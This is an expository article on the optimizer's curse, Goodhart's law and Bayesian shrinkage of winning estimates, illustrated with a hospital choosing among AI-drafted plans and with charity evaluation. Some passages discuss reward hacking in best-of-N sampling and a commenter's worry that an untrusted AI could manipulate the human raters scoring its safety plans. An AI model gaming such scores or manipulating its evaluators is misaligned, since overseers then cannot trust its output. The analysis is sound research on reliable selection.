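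Suppose that one score in 100 contains a slip, such as a figure in seconds that someone entered as minutes. The slips are so large, and vary so much in size, that any plan with a slip beats every plan without one, and the plan with the largest slip wins regardless of its true value. The hospital's other figures are unchanged. With 10 plans, there is a 90% chance that no score contains a slip, and the winner's true value averages 12.5 minutes. With 100 plans, that chance is 37%, and the average falls to 11.7 minutes. With 1,000 plans, a slip is practically certain, and the average is 10 minutes, the same as for a plan picked at random. The winner's average true value is highest when the hospital drafts about 20 plans.

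*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this happens under certain conditions. Its theorems concern the options whose score exceeds some bar, as the bar rises without limit. This is close to drawing more candidates, because the winner of a larger group usually clears a higher bar. Suppose the errors are independent of the true values and heavy-tailed in a slightly stricter sense, and the tail of the true values is lighter by more than a factor proportional to the height of the bar. Then the average true value of the options above the bar returns to the average of all options.

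The proof divides the possible true values into four ranges. In the middle range, which contains nearly all plans, the tail of the error distribution is so flat that a plan worth 14 minutes is hardly more likely to score above a very high threshold than a plan worth 8, so such a score is almost no evidence of quality. The other three ranges, which cover very bad plans, very good ones and those in between, are too improbable to change the average much.

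A companion theorem covers light-tailed errors, where the probability of a large error falls faster than any exponential. If these errors are independent of the true values, and the true values have no upper limit, then the average true value of the plans that clear the bar grows without limit as the bar rises. A plan that is one minute better needs one minute less error to clear the bar, and when the bar is very high, the smaller error is far more likely.

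A reader of Thomas and Kwa's post objected that "catastrophic" is too strong a word for a winner that is merely average, because being no better off than before is not very bad. Thomas and Kwa replied that the term echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model trained on a new task completely loses an old one. They added that the selected option can be worse than average only if the errors depend on the true values.

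### Errors that depend on the true values

Dependence between errors and true values can spoil selection even with light tails and unbiased scores. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values are standard normal. Options within one standard deviation of the average receive normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options are scored perfectly. In the hospital, plans worth between 7 and 13 minutes would have errors of about 6 minutes, and the rest would have none. A very high score then almost always belongs to a middling plan with a large error, because a perfectly scored plan would have to be that good to score as high. Kwa and colleagues write that the winner's true value tends to the average, but on their assumptions the limit is one standard deviation above it, or 13 minutes, because the best of the middling plans need slightly smaller errors to reach the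 same score. Either way, adding candidates eventually stops improving the winner's true value, even though better plans are among them. If every plan had errors of 6 minutes, the winner's true value would grow without limit, so making the scores more accurate for the best and worst plans has made the selection worse.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out what happens if true values and errors are both normal but correlated with each other. With covariance c between them, the share of a very high score's lead that is real becomes

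(s² + c) / (s² + e² + 2c).

With c = 0 this is the earlier share, 36% for the hospital. If better plans tend to receive more negative errors (c = −6), the share falls to 23%. At c = −9 it is zero, because the scores are then unrelated to the true values. As long as the share is positive, a higher bar still selects better plans. But Majka and El-Mhamdi also prove that, among the plans above the bar, the correlation between score and true value shrinks toward zero as the bar rises. They call this case benign because the true value keeps rising, even though the score becomes less and less useful for ranking the top plans.

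When errors are heavy-tailed and depend on the true values, selecting for higher estimates can lead to worse choices. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong form. True values cannot fall below zero, and the lower an option's true value, the larger its error is likely to be. As the estimate required for selection rises, the average true value of the options that meet it falls to zero. In this example, the average falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail, because a huge error then occurs only on an even worse option. The heaviness of the tail is therefore not a complete measure of the danger.

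Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores of real AI systems behave like this, using two fairly small reward models. They examined the scores of 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. A direct search for texts with extreme scores found none high enough to produce the catastrophic case. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed, but the researchers measured scores rather than errors and could search only a tiny part of all possible texts. They also think the independence assumption probably fails in practice. Other researchers had already found that selecting strongly for high reward-model scores can lower true quality, which independent light-tailed errors could not cause.

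Thomas and Kwa apply their model to a case much like the director's, in which people use an untrusted AI to write plans for making AI safe and keep the plans that human raters score highly. They advise looking for an evaluator with light-tailed errors, or for a reason why the dependence would help. One commenter thought the model too simple for this use. The commenter argued that a good expert judges ordinary proposals soundly, but that superhumanly clever manipulation in a proposal would completely break the link between the expert's opinion and the proposal's quality, and the resulting error would look nothing like independent noise.

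### Competition between right and wrong answers

Independence fails in a simple way when a scoring model's scores vary more for wrong answers than for right ones. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) study this case for mathematics and coding problems, where each answer is either right or wrong. If the model generating the answers is correct with probability p, N attempts contain about Np right answers and N(1 − p) wrong ones. Best-of-N succeeds only if a right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

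As N grows, whether the top-scoring answer is right depends on the upper tails of the score distributions for right and wrong answers. Yano and colleagues find three regimes. Accuracy tends to 100% if the tail of the right answers dominates, to zero if the tail of the wrong answers dominates, and to a value in between in a critical regime. If scores are normally distributed, the group with the larger standard deviation dominates, whatever the means are. If the standard deviations are equal, the group with the higher mean dominates. The critical regime then occurs only if the two distributions are identical.

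A different rule applies when N is small. Going from one attempt to two helps if a random right answer usually outscores a random wrong one, which for normal scores means that right answers have the higher mean. Combining the two rules gives four patterns: steady improvement, steady decline, a dip followed by a recovery, and a rise followed by a fall, which Yano and colleagues call reward hacking. With normal scores, reward hacking occurs when right answers have the higher mean and wrong answers have the larger standard deviation.

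Suppose half of the hospital's plans are sound, with scores that average 16 minutes and have a standard deviation of 4. The other half have a hidden flaw, and their scores average 10 minutes with a standard deviation of 6. With 5 plans of each kind, the best sound plan scores 20.7 on average and the best flawed plan 17.0. With 500 of each, the best sound plan averages 28.1 and the best flawed plan 28.2, so the hospital is about as likely to pick a flawed plan as a sound one. With 10,000 of each, the best flawed plan scores nearly 2 minutes higher on average than the best sound plan.

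Yano and colleagues estimate the turning point as

n* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

For the hospital, this gives n* = e^4.5, or about 90 plans. The two top scores become equal much later, at around 900 plans, because the formula relies on √(2 ln N), which is too high at these numbers. But accuracy starts to fall before then, and in simulations with normally distributed scores it peaked at a number of attempts close to n*. The estimate is extremely sensitive to the spreads. If the flawed plans' scores had a standard deviation of 5 instead of 6, n* would be e^18, or about 66 million.

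The tests on real scores used 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model, with 10,000 answers for each pairing and six reward models to score them. Right answers had the higher mean score in 89% of cases. In 71%, they had the higher mean and wrong answers had the larger spread, a combination that eventually makes accuracy fall as more answers are drawn, if the scores are normally distributed. Yet accuracy over all the problems kept rising. With the smallest reward model, it rose from 32.6% with 32 answers to 37.3% with 8,192. For many problems, accuracy would presumably start to fall only with more answers than people would ever draw.

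On the problems where reward hacking occurred, accuracy with the same reward model fell from 15.8% to 3.7%. Yano and colleagues selected these problems because accuracy declined on them, so the figures indicate how severe the effect can be but not how common it is.

They also tested a rule for stopping early. As the answers come in, a program fits two bell curves to their scores and assumes the higher one represents the right answers. It stops the search if the lower curve is wider and the estimated turning point has passed. On the problems with reward hacking, the rule raised final accuracy from 3.7% to 7.9%. Across all problems, it barely changed accuracy and used 28% less computation.

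The rule depends on the scores falling into two groups, with the better answers in the higher-scoring group. Plans for an emergency department are not simply right or wrong, and Yano and colleagues leave such open-ended tasks to future work. The hospital could still run into the same problem if its worst plans are also the hardest to score.

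## Correcting estimates by shrinking them toward a prior

A hospital that cannot improve its scoring can still correct the scores it has. In *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler recommend treating each score as evidence about a plan's true value and combining it with the prior by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities given new evidence. They call this "disciplined skepticism", in which the decision maker doubts high scores by an amount that follows from stated assumptions about the plans and the scoring.

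### The formula

Take a single plan. Before seeing its score, the director thinks its true value has a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The score V is the true value plus an independent normal error with standard deviation e. By Bayes' rule, the probability of any particular true value μ, once the score is known, is proportional to how probable μ was beforehand times how probable the score V would be if μ were correct. Leaving out constants, that product is

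exp[−(μ − m)²/(2s²)] × exp[−(V − μ)²/(2e²)].

Multiplying the two exponentials adds their exponents. The sum is a quadratic in μ, so the result is another normal distribution, known as the posterior. Its mean lies at its peak, where the slope of the combined exponent is zero:

(m − μ)/s² + (V − μ)/e² = 0.

Solving for μ gives (e²m + s²V)/(s² + e²), which is the same as

corrected value = m + α(V − m), where α = s²/(s² + e²) = 1/(1 + (e/s)²).

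The shrinkage factor α is the fraction of the score's excess over the prior mean that the director should keep. For the hospital, m is 10 minutes, s is 3 and e is 4, so α is 9/25, or 0.36. The winning plan's score of 22 is 12 minutes above the prior mean, and keeping 36% of that excess gives a corrected value of 14.3 minutes. The posterior's standard deviation is e√α, or 2.4 minutes. The plan's true value therefore has about a 95% chance of lying between 9.6 and 19.0 minutes, and less than one chance in 1,000 of being as high as 22.

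α depends only on the ratio of e to s. If scoring is perfect, α is 1 and the score needs no correction. If the errors are as spread out as the true values, α is one half, as it was for Rasmusen's manager. If the errors are far more spread out than the true values, α is close to zero and the score barely affects the corrected value. Halving the hospital's errors to 2 minutes would raise α to 0.69 and the corrected value of a score of 22 to 18.3.

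### Why corrected values do not disappoint

Corrected values, unlike raw scores, are right on average even for the plan that wins. Let v_i be the corrected value of plan i, meaning the average true value of that plan given the whole list of scores. The director picks the plan with the highest v_i, which we can call w. For any particular list of scores, w is always the same plan, because the director uses nothing but the scores to choose it. The average true value of plan w, given that list, is therefore v_w. This holds for every list the scoring could produce, so it also holds on average over all of them:

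average of (μ_w − v_w) = 0.

The proof does not require normal distributions, and the errors can be correlated or unequal in size. But v_i must be the actual average of plan i's true value given the scores, so both the prior and the description of the errors have to be right. If they are, picking the plan with the highest corrected value is also the director's best choice, since no other plan has a higher average true value given the scores.

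Smith and Winkler attribute the difference to "proper conditioning". The raw scores (V) are unbiased given the true values (mu), and the corrected values are unbiased given the scores. A decision maker can use only the second property because, as they write, when making the decision "we know V but we do not know mu".

An estimate usually can't be right on average both among plans with the same true value and among plans with the same score. Plans truly worth 16 minutes score 16 on average, which the correction lowers to 12.2, while plans truly worth 4 minutes are corrected to 7.8 on average. The correction therefore underestimates the hospital's best plans and overestimates its worst. But the director sees only the scores, not the true values, and among plans that scored 22, for example, the corrected value is right on average.

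Picking the highest adjusted figure does not bring the optimizer's curse back, though another reader of the same post objected that it must, because the adjusted figures are themselves estimates. The objection would be right if their errors averaged zero for given true values, but they average zero for given scores. Since the choice depends only on the scores, no further correction is needed, and shrinking the 14.3 a second time would make it too low.

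### Why the number of candidates drops out

The formula contains the score, the prior and the size of the errors, but not the number of plans (N). A plan that scores 22 has a corrected value of 14.3 whether the AI system drafted 10 plans or 1,000. The overstatement still grows with the number of plans, and the table shows how both can be true.

| Plans drafted | Chance that the top score reaches 22 | Average top score | Average discount on the top score | Discount on a score of 22 |
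|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 17.7 | 4.9 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 56% | 22.5 | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 26.2 | 10.4 | 7.7 |

Drafting more plans raises the top score, and a higher score gets a larger discount, but the number of plans doesn't change the expected value of a plan with a given score. If the front-desk plan scores 22, the director can work out from that score alone that its error is probably positive. Since the errors and the true values are all independent, learning that 99 other plans scored less adds no information about the front-desk plan.

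Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, illustrated this with a simulation of drug screening. Each run had ten drugs. Their true effects had a standard deviation of 1 and the measurement errors had a standard deviation of 2, so α was 0.2. Senn recorded a randomly picked drug in 500 runs and the drug with the highest measurement in another 500. A line fitted to true effects against measured effects had a slope of 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the winners. The winners had higher measurements and higher true effects, but a given measurement predicted about the same true effect in both groups.

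### Dawid's paradox and the frequentist objection

The paradox in Senn's title comes from a 1994 paper by the statistician Philip Dawid. Dawid argued that posterior distributions are "already fully conditioned on the data", so it doesn't matter whether an analyst chose the quantity to estimate before seeing the data or because its measurement stood out. Harville (2022), in *Bayesian Inference Is Unaffected by Selection*, calls this the conventional wisdom and says people generally find it counterintuitive and even paradoxical. Dawid found no fault in the logic, but thought such an unwelcome conclusion should make Bayesians think harder about the priors that produce it.

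Senn (2013) explains in *Dawid's Selection Paradox* that those priors imply an oddly large amount of knowledge. A director who declares that true values are normal with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3 claims to know as much as someone who has seen the true values of thousands of plans. In Senn's simulations, even 1,000 true values reproduced the underlying curve only fairly well. Another 99 noisy scores add almost nothing to that much knowledge.

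In a reply to Senn's article, Dawid warned that choosing a quantity by some kind of optimisation can greatly increase the prior's influence on the answer. In the hospital example, if s were 5 instead of 3, the corrected value would rise only from 10.7 minutes to 11.2 for a plan that scored 12, but from 14.3 to 17.3 for the plan that scored 22.

Frequentist statisticians also object that the correction can fail over many repetitions of the whole procedure with the same true values, which is how they judge a method. If all 100 plans are worth exactly 12 minutes, the winner's score averages 22.0 and its corrected value averages 14.3, which is still 2.3 minutes too high. With 1,000 such plans the excess is 3.4 minutes, so the number of candidates still matters.

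A Bayesian can reply that if true values have a standard deviation of 3, it is practically impossible for 100 plans to have identical values, and that the sets of true values for which the correction is too severe balance those for which it is too mild. This is correct, but it will only satisfy someone who accepts the prior. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) instead develops frequentist estimates and confidence intervals that are valid given which option won.

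Part of the disagreement is about how the winning score was produced. According to *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020), most Bayesians until recently shared Dawid's view that selection calls for no change. García Rasines's *Selective Inference* describes two procedures that lead to different answers. In the hospital example, the AI system could keep writing new plans, scoring each one once, until a plan scores at least 20. Or it could keep rescoring the same plan, with a fresh error each time, until that plan scores at least 20.

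Suppose the director ends up with a plan that scored 22 in both cases. If the system wrote a new plan each time, the corrected value is 14.3, as before. If it rescored one plan, the corrected value is only just over 10, because almost any plan would eventually reach that score. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (Yekutieli, 2008) shows that a Bayesian has to adjust for selection when the true value is a fixed constant, and also when the prior is non-informative, meaning roughly that it favours no value over another.

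Senn similarly warns that if an experimenter splits 200 measurements of one drug into ten groups and reports only the highest group average, a Bayesian must allow for the selection. In the hospital example, this is like having 100 analysts score a single plan independently and giving the director only the highest score. If that score is 22, the corrected value is 11.6 minutes. With ten analysts, it would be 13.5. The number of scores matters here because they are all for the same plan.

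### Letting the batch supply the prior

The director took the prior from other hospitals' projects. The AI system's plans may be better or worse as a group than those projects, and the other 99 scores are evidence about that. A hierarchical model uses this evidence by treating the batch's average as an unknown quantity with its own prior. Smith and Winkler used such models, as did Gelman's group, as Gelman recounts in *The optimizer's curse*.

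Suppose half of the prior variance of 9 comes from differences between batches and half from differences between plans in the same batch. The winner's score of 22 minutes then shrinks to 10.5 if the other 99 scores average 7, to 12.7 if they average 10, and to 14.9 if they average 13. Before seeing the other scores, the director could attribute part of the 22 to an exceptionally good batch. An average of 10 rules that out, which is why 12.7 is lower than the original estimate of 14.3.

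The number of candidates now affects the correction somewhat, because more scores give a better estimate of the batch's average. If only four other plans had scores, averaging 7, the 22 would shrink to 12.6 instead of 10.5. But Senn points out that it still makes no difference whether the plan came first. A plan in the middle of the ranking is corrected in the same way, using its own score and the average of the others.

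Coming first does matter if the director hears only the winning score. *Demystifying the Bias from Selective Inference* (2016) defines selection bias as the difference between two posterior means for the winner, one that ignores its rank and one that uses it. The two can differ when the batch's quality is uncertain. A top score of 22 is high for a batch of 10 but low for a batch of 1,000, which suggests that the larger batch was poor. Something like this may be why some people are more suspicious of a 22 picked from 1,000 plans than of a 22 picked from 10.

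A low average score should raise the estimate of the winner if the cause is harsh scoring rather than poor plans. Suppose that every plan is again drawn independently from the original prior, and that half of the error variance comes from an error shared by all the candidates. If the other 99 scores average 7, the shared error most likely lowered every score by about 3 minutes, so the director should add that back before shrinking. The score of 22 is then corrected to 17.8, compared with 14.8 if the others average 13. With an average of 7, the director cannot tell from the scores alone whether the plans were poor, which would make the winner worth 10.5 minutes, or the scoring was harsh, which would make it worth 17.8.

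### Empirical Bayes and Tweedie's formula

Empirical Bayes methods estimate the whole prior from the scores. In the simplest version, the average of the 100 scores estimates m and their variance estimates s² + e². A director who knows e, perhaps because several analysts scored the same plans, can subtract e² from that variance to estimate s². If the scores average 10 and have a variance of 25, s² is 25 − 16 = 9 and α is again 0.36. If their variance were only 17, s² would be 1 and α would be 0.06. Nearly all the differences between the scores would then be error, and the winner's score of 22 would shrink to 10.7.

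This approach has a justification that frequentists accept. In 1961, Willard James and Charles Stein proved that a shrinkage rule of this kind has a smaller total squared error, on average, than the raw measurements, whatever the true values are. The result applies to three or more quantities measured with independent normal errors of the same known size, or to four or more if the rule shrinks toward the measurements' own average. But it only guarantees a smaller total error across all the plans, so the estimate for a truly outstanding plan can come out much too low while the other estimates improve.

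Another version of empirical Bayes doesn't require the true values to follow a bell curve. Let p(v) be the density of the scores, which describes how common each score is. If the errors are normal, a result known as Tweedie's formula gives

corrected value = V + e² × (slope of ln p at V).

The formula follows from writing p(v) as a sum over all possible true values μ. Each term is the prior density of μ times a bell curve in v centred on μ, and the slope of that bell curve at v is its height times (μ − v)/e². Adding the slopes of all the terms shows that the slope of p at v is p(v)/e² times the average of μ − v among plans that score v. Dividing by p(v) turns the slope of p into the slope of ln p, and rearranging gives the formula.

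For the hospital's normal distribution of scores, the slope of ln p at 22 is −12/25. Multiplying this by 16 gives −7.7, so the corrected value is again 14.3. If scores around 22 instead became half as common with every 2 extra minutes, the slope would be −0.35 and the corrected value 16.5, regardless of which prior produced that pattern. When the slope is steeper, plans scoring just below 22 outnumber those scoring just above it by a wider margin, so a plan at 22 is more likely to have reached that score through a positive error.

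Geneticists use the formula in studies that scan the genome for variants linked to a trait, where the strongest measured effects tend to be overestimates. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes a method that estimates ln p by first dividing the range of measurements into intervals of equal width. *SumVg* applies the formula to estimate how much of a trait's heritability all the variants explain together. Such studies may have a million measurements. The hospital has 100 scores, with only one or two near 22, so its estimate of the slope there would be very unreliable.

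### When some estimates are more reliable than others

Shrinkage doesn't change the order of plans that have the same prior and whose estimates have the same normal error distribution. When the error distributions differ, it can rank a plan with a careful estimate of 19 minutes above one with a quick estimate of 22. If the prior has a mean of 10 minutes and a standard deviation of 3, and the errors have a standard deviation of 4 minutes for the quick estimate and 2 for the careful one, the quick estimate shrinks to 14.3 minutes and the careful one to 16.2.

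The effect is larger when reliability varies more. Suppose the true effects of charitable programmes, in lives saved per million dollars, have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100. The errors have a standard deviation of 50 in careful evaluations, so α is 0.8, and 200 in speculative ones, so α is 0.2. A careful estimate of 150 shrinks to 120, while a speculative estimate of 400 shrinks to 80. The speculative estimate would have to be 600, four times the careful one, to shrink to the same value.

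A donor who wants to save as many lives as possible on average should choose the programme with the careful estimate. The speculative programme still has about one chance in three of being better, because both true effects remain uncertain after the correction, with a standard deviation of 89 lives for the speculative programme and 45 for the other.

A blog post from February 2026, which prompted Gelman's article on the curse, reported 10,000 simulations of this choice, with 15 programmes of each kind. A speculative programme had the highest raw estimate 93% of the time, and choosing it was usually a mistake. Ignoring the speculative programmes saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the highest raw estimate.

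The highest of 15 draws is on average about 1.74 standard deviations above the mean, which explains the size of the gap. The best-looking careful programme has an average estimate of 194 lives and an average true effect of 155. Because speculative programmes have larger errors, the best-looking one has an average estimate twice as high, at 388 lives, but an average true effect only half as large, at 78.

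When the simulation used corrected values instead, it picked a careful programme about 90% of the time and chose the right kind of programme about 75% of the time. This saved slightly more lives than ignoring the speculative programmes, because occasionally a speculative estimate was still the highest after correction. In a later simulation, the standard deviation of the errors ranged evenly from 1 to 200 across the programmes. Choosing by raw estimates again favoured programmes with noisy estimates. The chosen programme had a median estimate of 321 lives and a median true effect of 111.

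A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* made a similar point with boxes of gold coins. One box is marked 50 and holds exactly 50 coins. Nine others hold 45 coins each but are marked with numbers between 36 and 60, because each number is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. Anyone who took the box marked 60 would get 45 coins.

Someone who knows that boxes of this kind hold about 45 coins should be as wary of an estimate of 60 from a single noisy box as from one of nine. The commenter saw the discount as a correction for multiple comparisons, since one of nine noisy boxes is likely to get a high estimate. That explains why one box was estimated at 60, but not how far to discount the estimate.

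The charity simulation assumed that careful and speculative programmes had the same spread of true effects, and this assumption counts against the speculative ones. If the true effects of speculative programmes were four times as spread out, with a standard deviation of 400, α would be 0.8 for both kinds, and the speculative estimate of 400 would shrink only to 320, far above 120. Someone who favours speculative projects can therefore admit that the estimates are very noisy but argue that the true effects vary just as widely. That argument is about the prior, so a better evaluation of one programme would do little to resolve it.

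### When an extreme score is itself a warning

If the director doesn't know which scores are reliable, an extreme score can itself be a sign of unreliability. Denrell and Liu (2012) argue this about people in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*. They consider players whose success in one round makes success in the next more likely, much more so for some players than for others. A near-perfect record then often belongs to someone whose early luck led to further success, and the players with the highest expected skill are those with very good records that fall short of the best. In their account, it matters whether skill alone can produce an extreme result or whether luck is also necessary.

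The same thing can happen to the hospital's plans. Suppose nine in ten scores have errors with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, and one in ten comes from a faulty analysis whose errors have a standard deviation of 12 minutes. The director cannot tell which scores are faulty. The correct α is 0.69 for a sound score and 0.06 for a faulty one, so the director has to average the two values, weighting each by the probability that the score is of that kind.

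| Score | Chance that the analysis was sound | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 95% | 12.6 |
| 16 | 90% | 13.8 |
| 18 | 76% | 14.3 |
| 20 | 48% | 13.6 |
| 22 | 16% | 11.9 |
| 25 | 1% | 11.0 |

The best choice in the table is a plan that scores 18. A plan that scores 22 is worth less on average than one that scores 14, because a sound analysis would hardly ever produce a score that high.

The combined errors in this example are symmetrical and single-peaked, with the same distribution for every plan, so Rasmusen's conditions for the highest estimate to remain the best pick are not quite enough. The highest estimate is guaranteed to remain the best pick, for any prior, if the logarithm of the error density is concave, meaning that its graph never bends upward. Normal errors meet this condition, but a mixture of small and large normal errors does not.

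With errors of this kind, as with the slips between seconds and minutes, a long search can harm a director who picks by raw score. A director who picks by corrected value would choose a plan that scored 18 over one that scored 25. If the prior and the error model are right, extra plans cannot make that director's choice worse on average, because the earlier plans are still available.

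## What shrinkage assumes, and the dispute over it

The hospital's director could correct the winning score exactly because the example supplied a prior and an error size that happened to be right. Few people who have to choose between real plans are so well informed. The case for shrinking their scores rests on four premises:

1. The prior fits the class of plans under consideration.
2. The decision maker knows how large the errors in the scores are.
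3. The errors behave the same way among the plans that a search selects as they do among ordinary plans.
4. The decision maker can check the scores against what earlier plans achieved.

If these assumptions hold, the winner's corrected value is right on average, and the plan with the highest corrected value is the best one to pick. Smith and Winkler's proof doesn't depend on observed outcomes, but nobody can tell whether the prior and the error model are any good without them. The dispute is about how often the assumptions hold and what to do when they don't, and hardly anyone in it doubts the proof.

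### Where the prior comes from

Holden Karnofsky argued for shrinkage in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), an essay published by GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. He criticized donors who multiply several rough guesses, treat the result as the expected value of a donation, and give to the charity with the highest estimate. By that logic, a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars is better than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75.

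The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate avoided this mistake by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, the site's average, to each beer's real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews then gets a rating of 4.0, and a beer with a hundred of them gets 4.9. Karnofsky approves, but notes that the site never justified adding ten reviews instead of 1 or 100. Adding 1 would give the beer with three reviews a 4.7, and adding 100 would give it a 3.7.

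Donors have no obvious average toward which to shrink their estimate of a charity's impact. They could compare a charity that gives children pills against parasitic worms with other deworming charities, with health charities, or with everything people do to help others. Nobody knows the average good done per dollar in any of these groups.

Karnofsky concludes that the right adjustment is often very large, but that people can rarely calculate it sensibly. Intuition draws on many kinds of experience at once, and a formal prior that includes only what its author can name and justify may be less accurate. Karnofsky concedes that relying on intuition can be an excuse for believing what one wants to believe, and hopes that open discussion will guard against this.

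The essay also rejects two shortcuts. Some donors take rough estimates more or less literally because, they say, they have only a weak prior. Karnofsky replies that everyone has some experience of how much their actions usually achieve. Other donors multiply an estimate that looks too good by a round figure such as 10%, but the right discount depends on how rough the estimate is and how far it lies from the prior. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims that an action is worth X, on evidence so thin that the error also has a standard deviation of X. The corrected value is then X/(X² + 1), so a claim of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001. Even if a donor cut a claim of a million by 99.99%, the result would be 100, whereas the formula gives about a millionth.

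The philosopher Toby Ord, of the charity recommender Giving What We Can, commented that estimates need adjusting but that the prior need not be normal, or even normal on a logarithmic scale. Some health programmes, for example, do harm, and others save more money than they cost. The prior's shape matters a lot for extravagant claims. Bigger claims end up with smaller corrected values under a normal prior, because it makes enormous true values practically impossible, but not under a prior with a heavy enough tail.

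Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much depends on the prior's spread. He started from an estimate that treating the parasitic disease schistosomiasis saves a life for about $100, and assumed that only one charity in 20 working on the disease does that well. If the middle 95% of these charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10, the typical one saves a life for $260. If they differ by a factor of 10,000, the figure is $4,500. Barry thought this was the main disagreement between GiveWell and Giving What We Can, which based its recommendations largely on such estimates.

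### "Unworkable" without data

Christian Smith, who had been responsible for GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness analyses, published a more thorough objection, *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), on the website Coverage Critic. Smith accepts that shrinkage may work very well for an organisation with long records of both its forecasts and its results. But Smith calls the Bayesian solution "unworkable" in most cases where donors face the optimizer's curse, because the necessary data do not exist.

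David Chapman, a writer, uses the term "wrong-way reduction" for replacing a hard problem with a simple procedure that requires something people don't have, in this case the prior. Christian Smith describes trying to guess the chance that someone will develop whole-brain emulation, a working computer copy of a human brain, within a lifetime. The first guess is 1 in 10,000, the second is 1 in 100, and the compromise is 1 in 1,000. Once that number is in a formula, it looks as reliable as the odds of a coin toss.

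Treating all possibilities as equally likely doesn't always help. It works for someone who knows that a friend is in a coffee shop one block away but not in which direction, because a wrong guess means only a short walk. But someone evaluating a vitamin programme that uses three times the dose researchers have tested would do better to ask an expert on vitamins than to assume an even chance that the benefits grow faster or slower than the dose.

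Christian Smith also thinks Karnofsky's position is unstable. Smith argues that people can put any prior they can describe into the formula, however poorly justified it is. If they can't describe one, they are simply thinking critically, and calling this a Bayesian adjustment makes it sound more rigorous than it is. Smith offers no alternative formula, but recommends favouring projects that look good under several different models, funding work whose results show up quickly, and learning more about the subject.

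Using several models is good advice, but the curse still applies. If the hospital evaluates 100 plans under ten models and picks the plan that the most models favour, some of those models probably overrate it. A director who relies on expert votes or hunches has the same problem, and Christian Smith acknowledges that informal comparisons can suffer from the curse. Lacking a good prior is therefore a reason to distrust the correction, but the winning score still shouldn't be taken at face value.

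### A prior that is twice too wide

Defenders of shrinkage also reply that a rough prior is better than none. In the hospital example, the plans' true values have a standard deviation of 3 minutes, but suppose the director believes it is 6. The shrinkage factor α is then 36/52, or 0.69, when it should be 0.36. With 100 plans, the winner's average score of 22.5 shrinks to 18.7, but its average true value is 14.5. The shrunken score still overstates the true value by an average of 4.2 minutes, compared with 8.0 for the raw score.

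| Plans drafted | Overstatement of raw score | With a prior twice too wide | With a prior half as wide as it should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9 | 2.6 | −1.8 |
| 100 | 8.0 | 4.2 | −3.0 |
| 1,000 | 10.4 | 5.4 | −3.8 |

The share of the overstatement that remains is (0.69 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36), or 52%, for any number of plans. Because the overstatement grows with the number of plans, the remaining error does too, whereas the number of plans doesn't affect the correction when the prior is right. If the director has the wrong mean, and thinks the average plan is worth 14 minutes instead of 10, every corrected value is 2.6 minutes too high, however many plans there are.

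A rough prior is much better than none for the hospital's forecast. As long as the prior's mean is right, this holds whatever spread the director assumes, because more than half of the variance in the hospital's scores is error. If error made up less than half, a prior that was far too narrow could make the forecast worse than using no prior.

Shrinkage may not improve the choice between plans if the prior is wrong. With the right prior, the careful estimate of 19 minutes shrinks to 16.2 and the quick estimate of 22 shrinks to 14.3, so the director picks the plan with the careful estimate. With a prior twice as wide as it should be, the careful estimate shrinks to 18.1 and the quick one to 18.3. The director then picks the plan with the quick estimate, as someone who ignored the prior would, and loses 1.9 minutes on average compared with the other plan.

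### How GiveWell sets its discounts

Several entrants in a contest for criticism of GiveWell's work said it was exposed to the optimizer's curse. GiveWell then explained its practice in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* in December 2023. Its models combine the size of a problem with a programme's effect and cost. GiveWell shrinks these inputs one by one, mostly by judgment, and does not adjust the final estimate. If each adjusted input is right on average and their errors are unrelated, the final estimate should be about right too.

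The best-known example is deworming. A trial in Kenya found that children who had received the pills earned about 10% more as adults. GiveWell multiplies this effect by 0.13. In a separate note, GiveWell explains that its prior for the effect was about 1%, and that the trial raised its best guess to about 1.4%.

The shrinkage factor α is smaller than the multiplier of 0.13 because the prior mean isn't zero. A result of about 10% moves the estimate from 1% to only 1.4%, about 4% of the gap between the prior mean and the result, so α is about 0.04. If both distributions were normal, the errors would be nearly five times as spread out as the true effects. Most of the 1.4% comes from the prior. With a prior mean of 2% and the same α, the best guess would be about 2.4%, and deworming would look about 70% more effective.

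GiveWell makes smaller adjustments for other programmes. It multiplies the measured effect of vitamin A supplements by 0.74, and leaves the measured effect of seasonal malaria medicine almost unchanged because the trials were good and their results were consistent.

These discounts depend on how large GiveWell thinks the errors are, and it has no objective measure of this for most of its inputs. Even when a trial reports a confidence interval, the interval covers only statistical noise and leaves out doubts about the study's design or about why the treatment works. The deworming trial, for instance, found a large rise in income but only small changes in things that might explain it, such as years of schooling.

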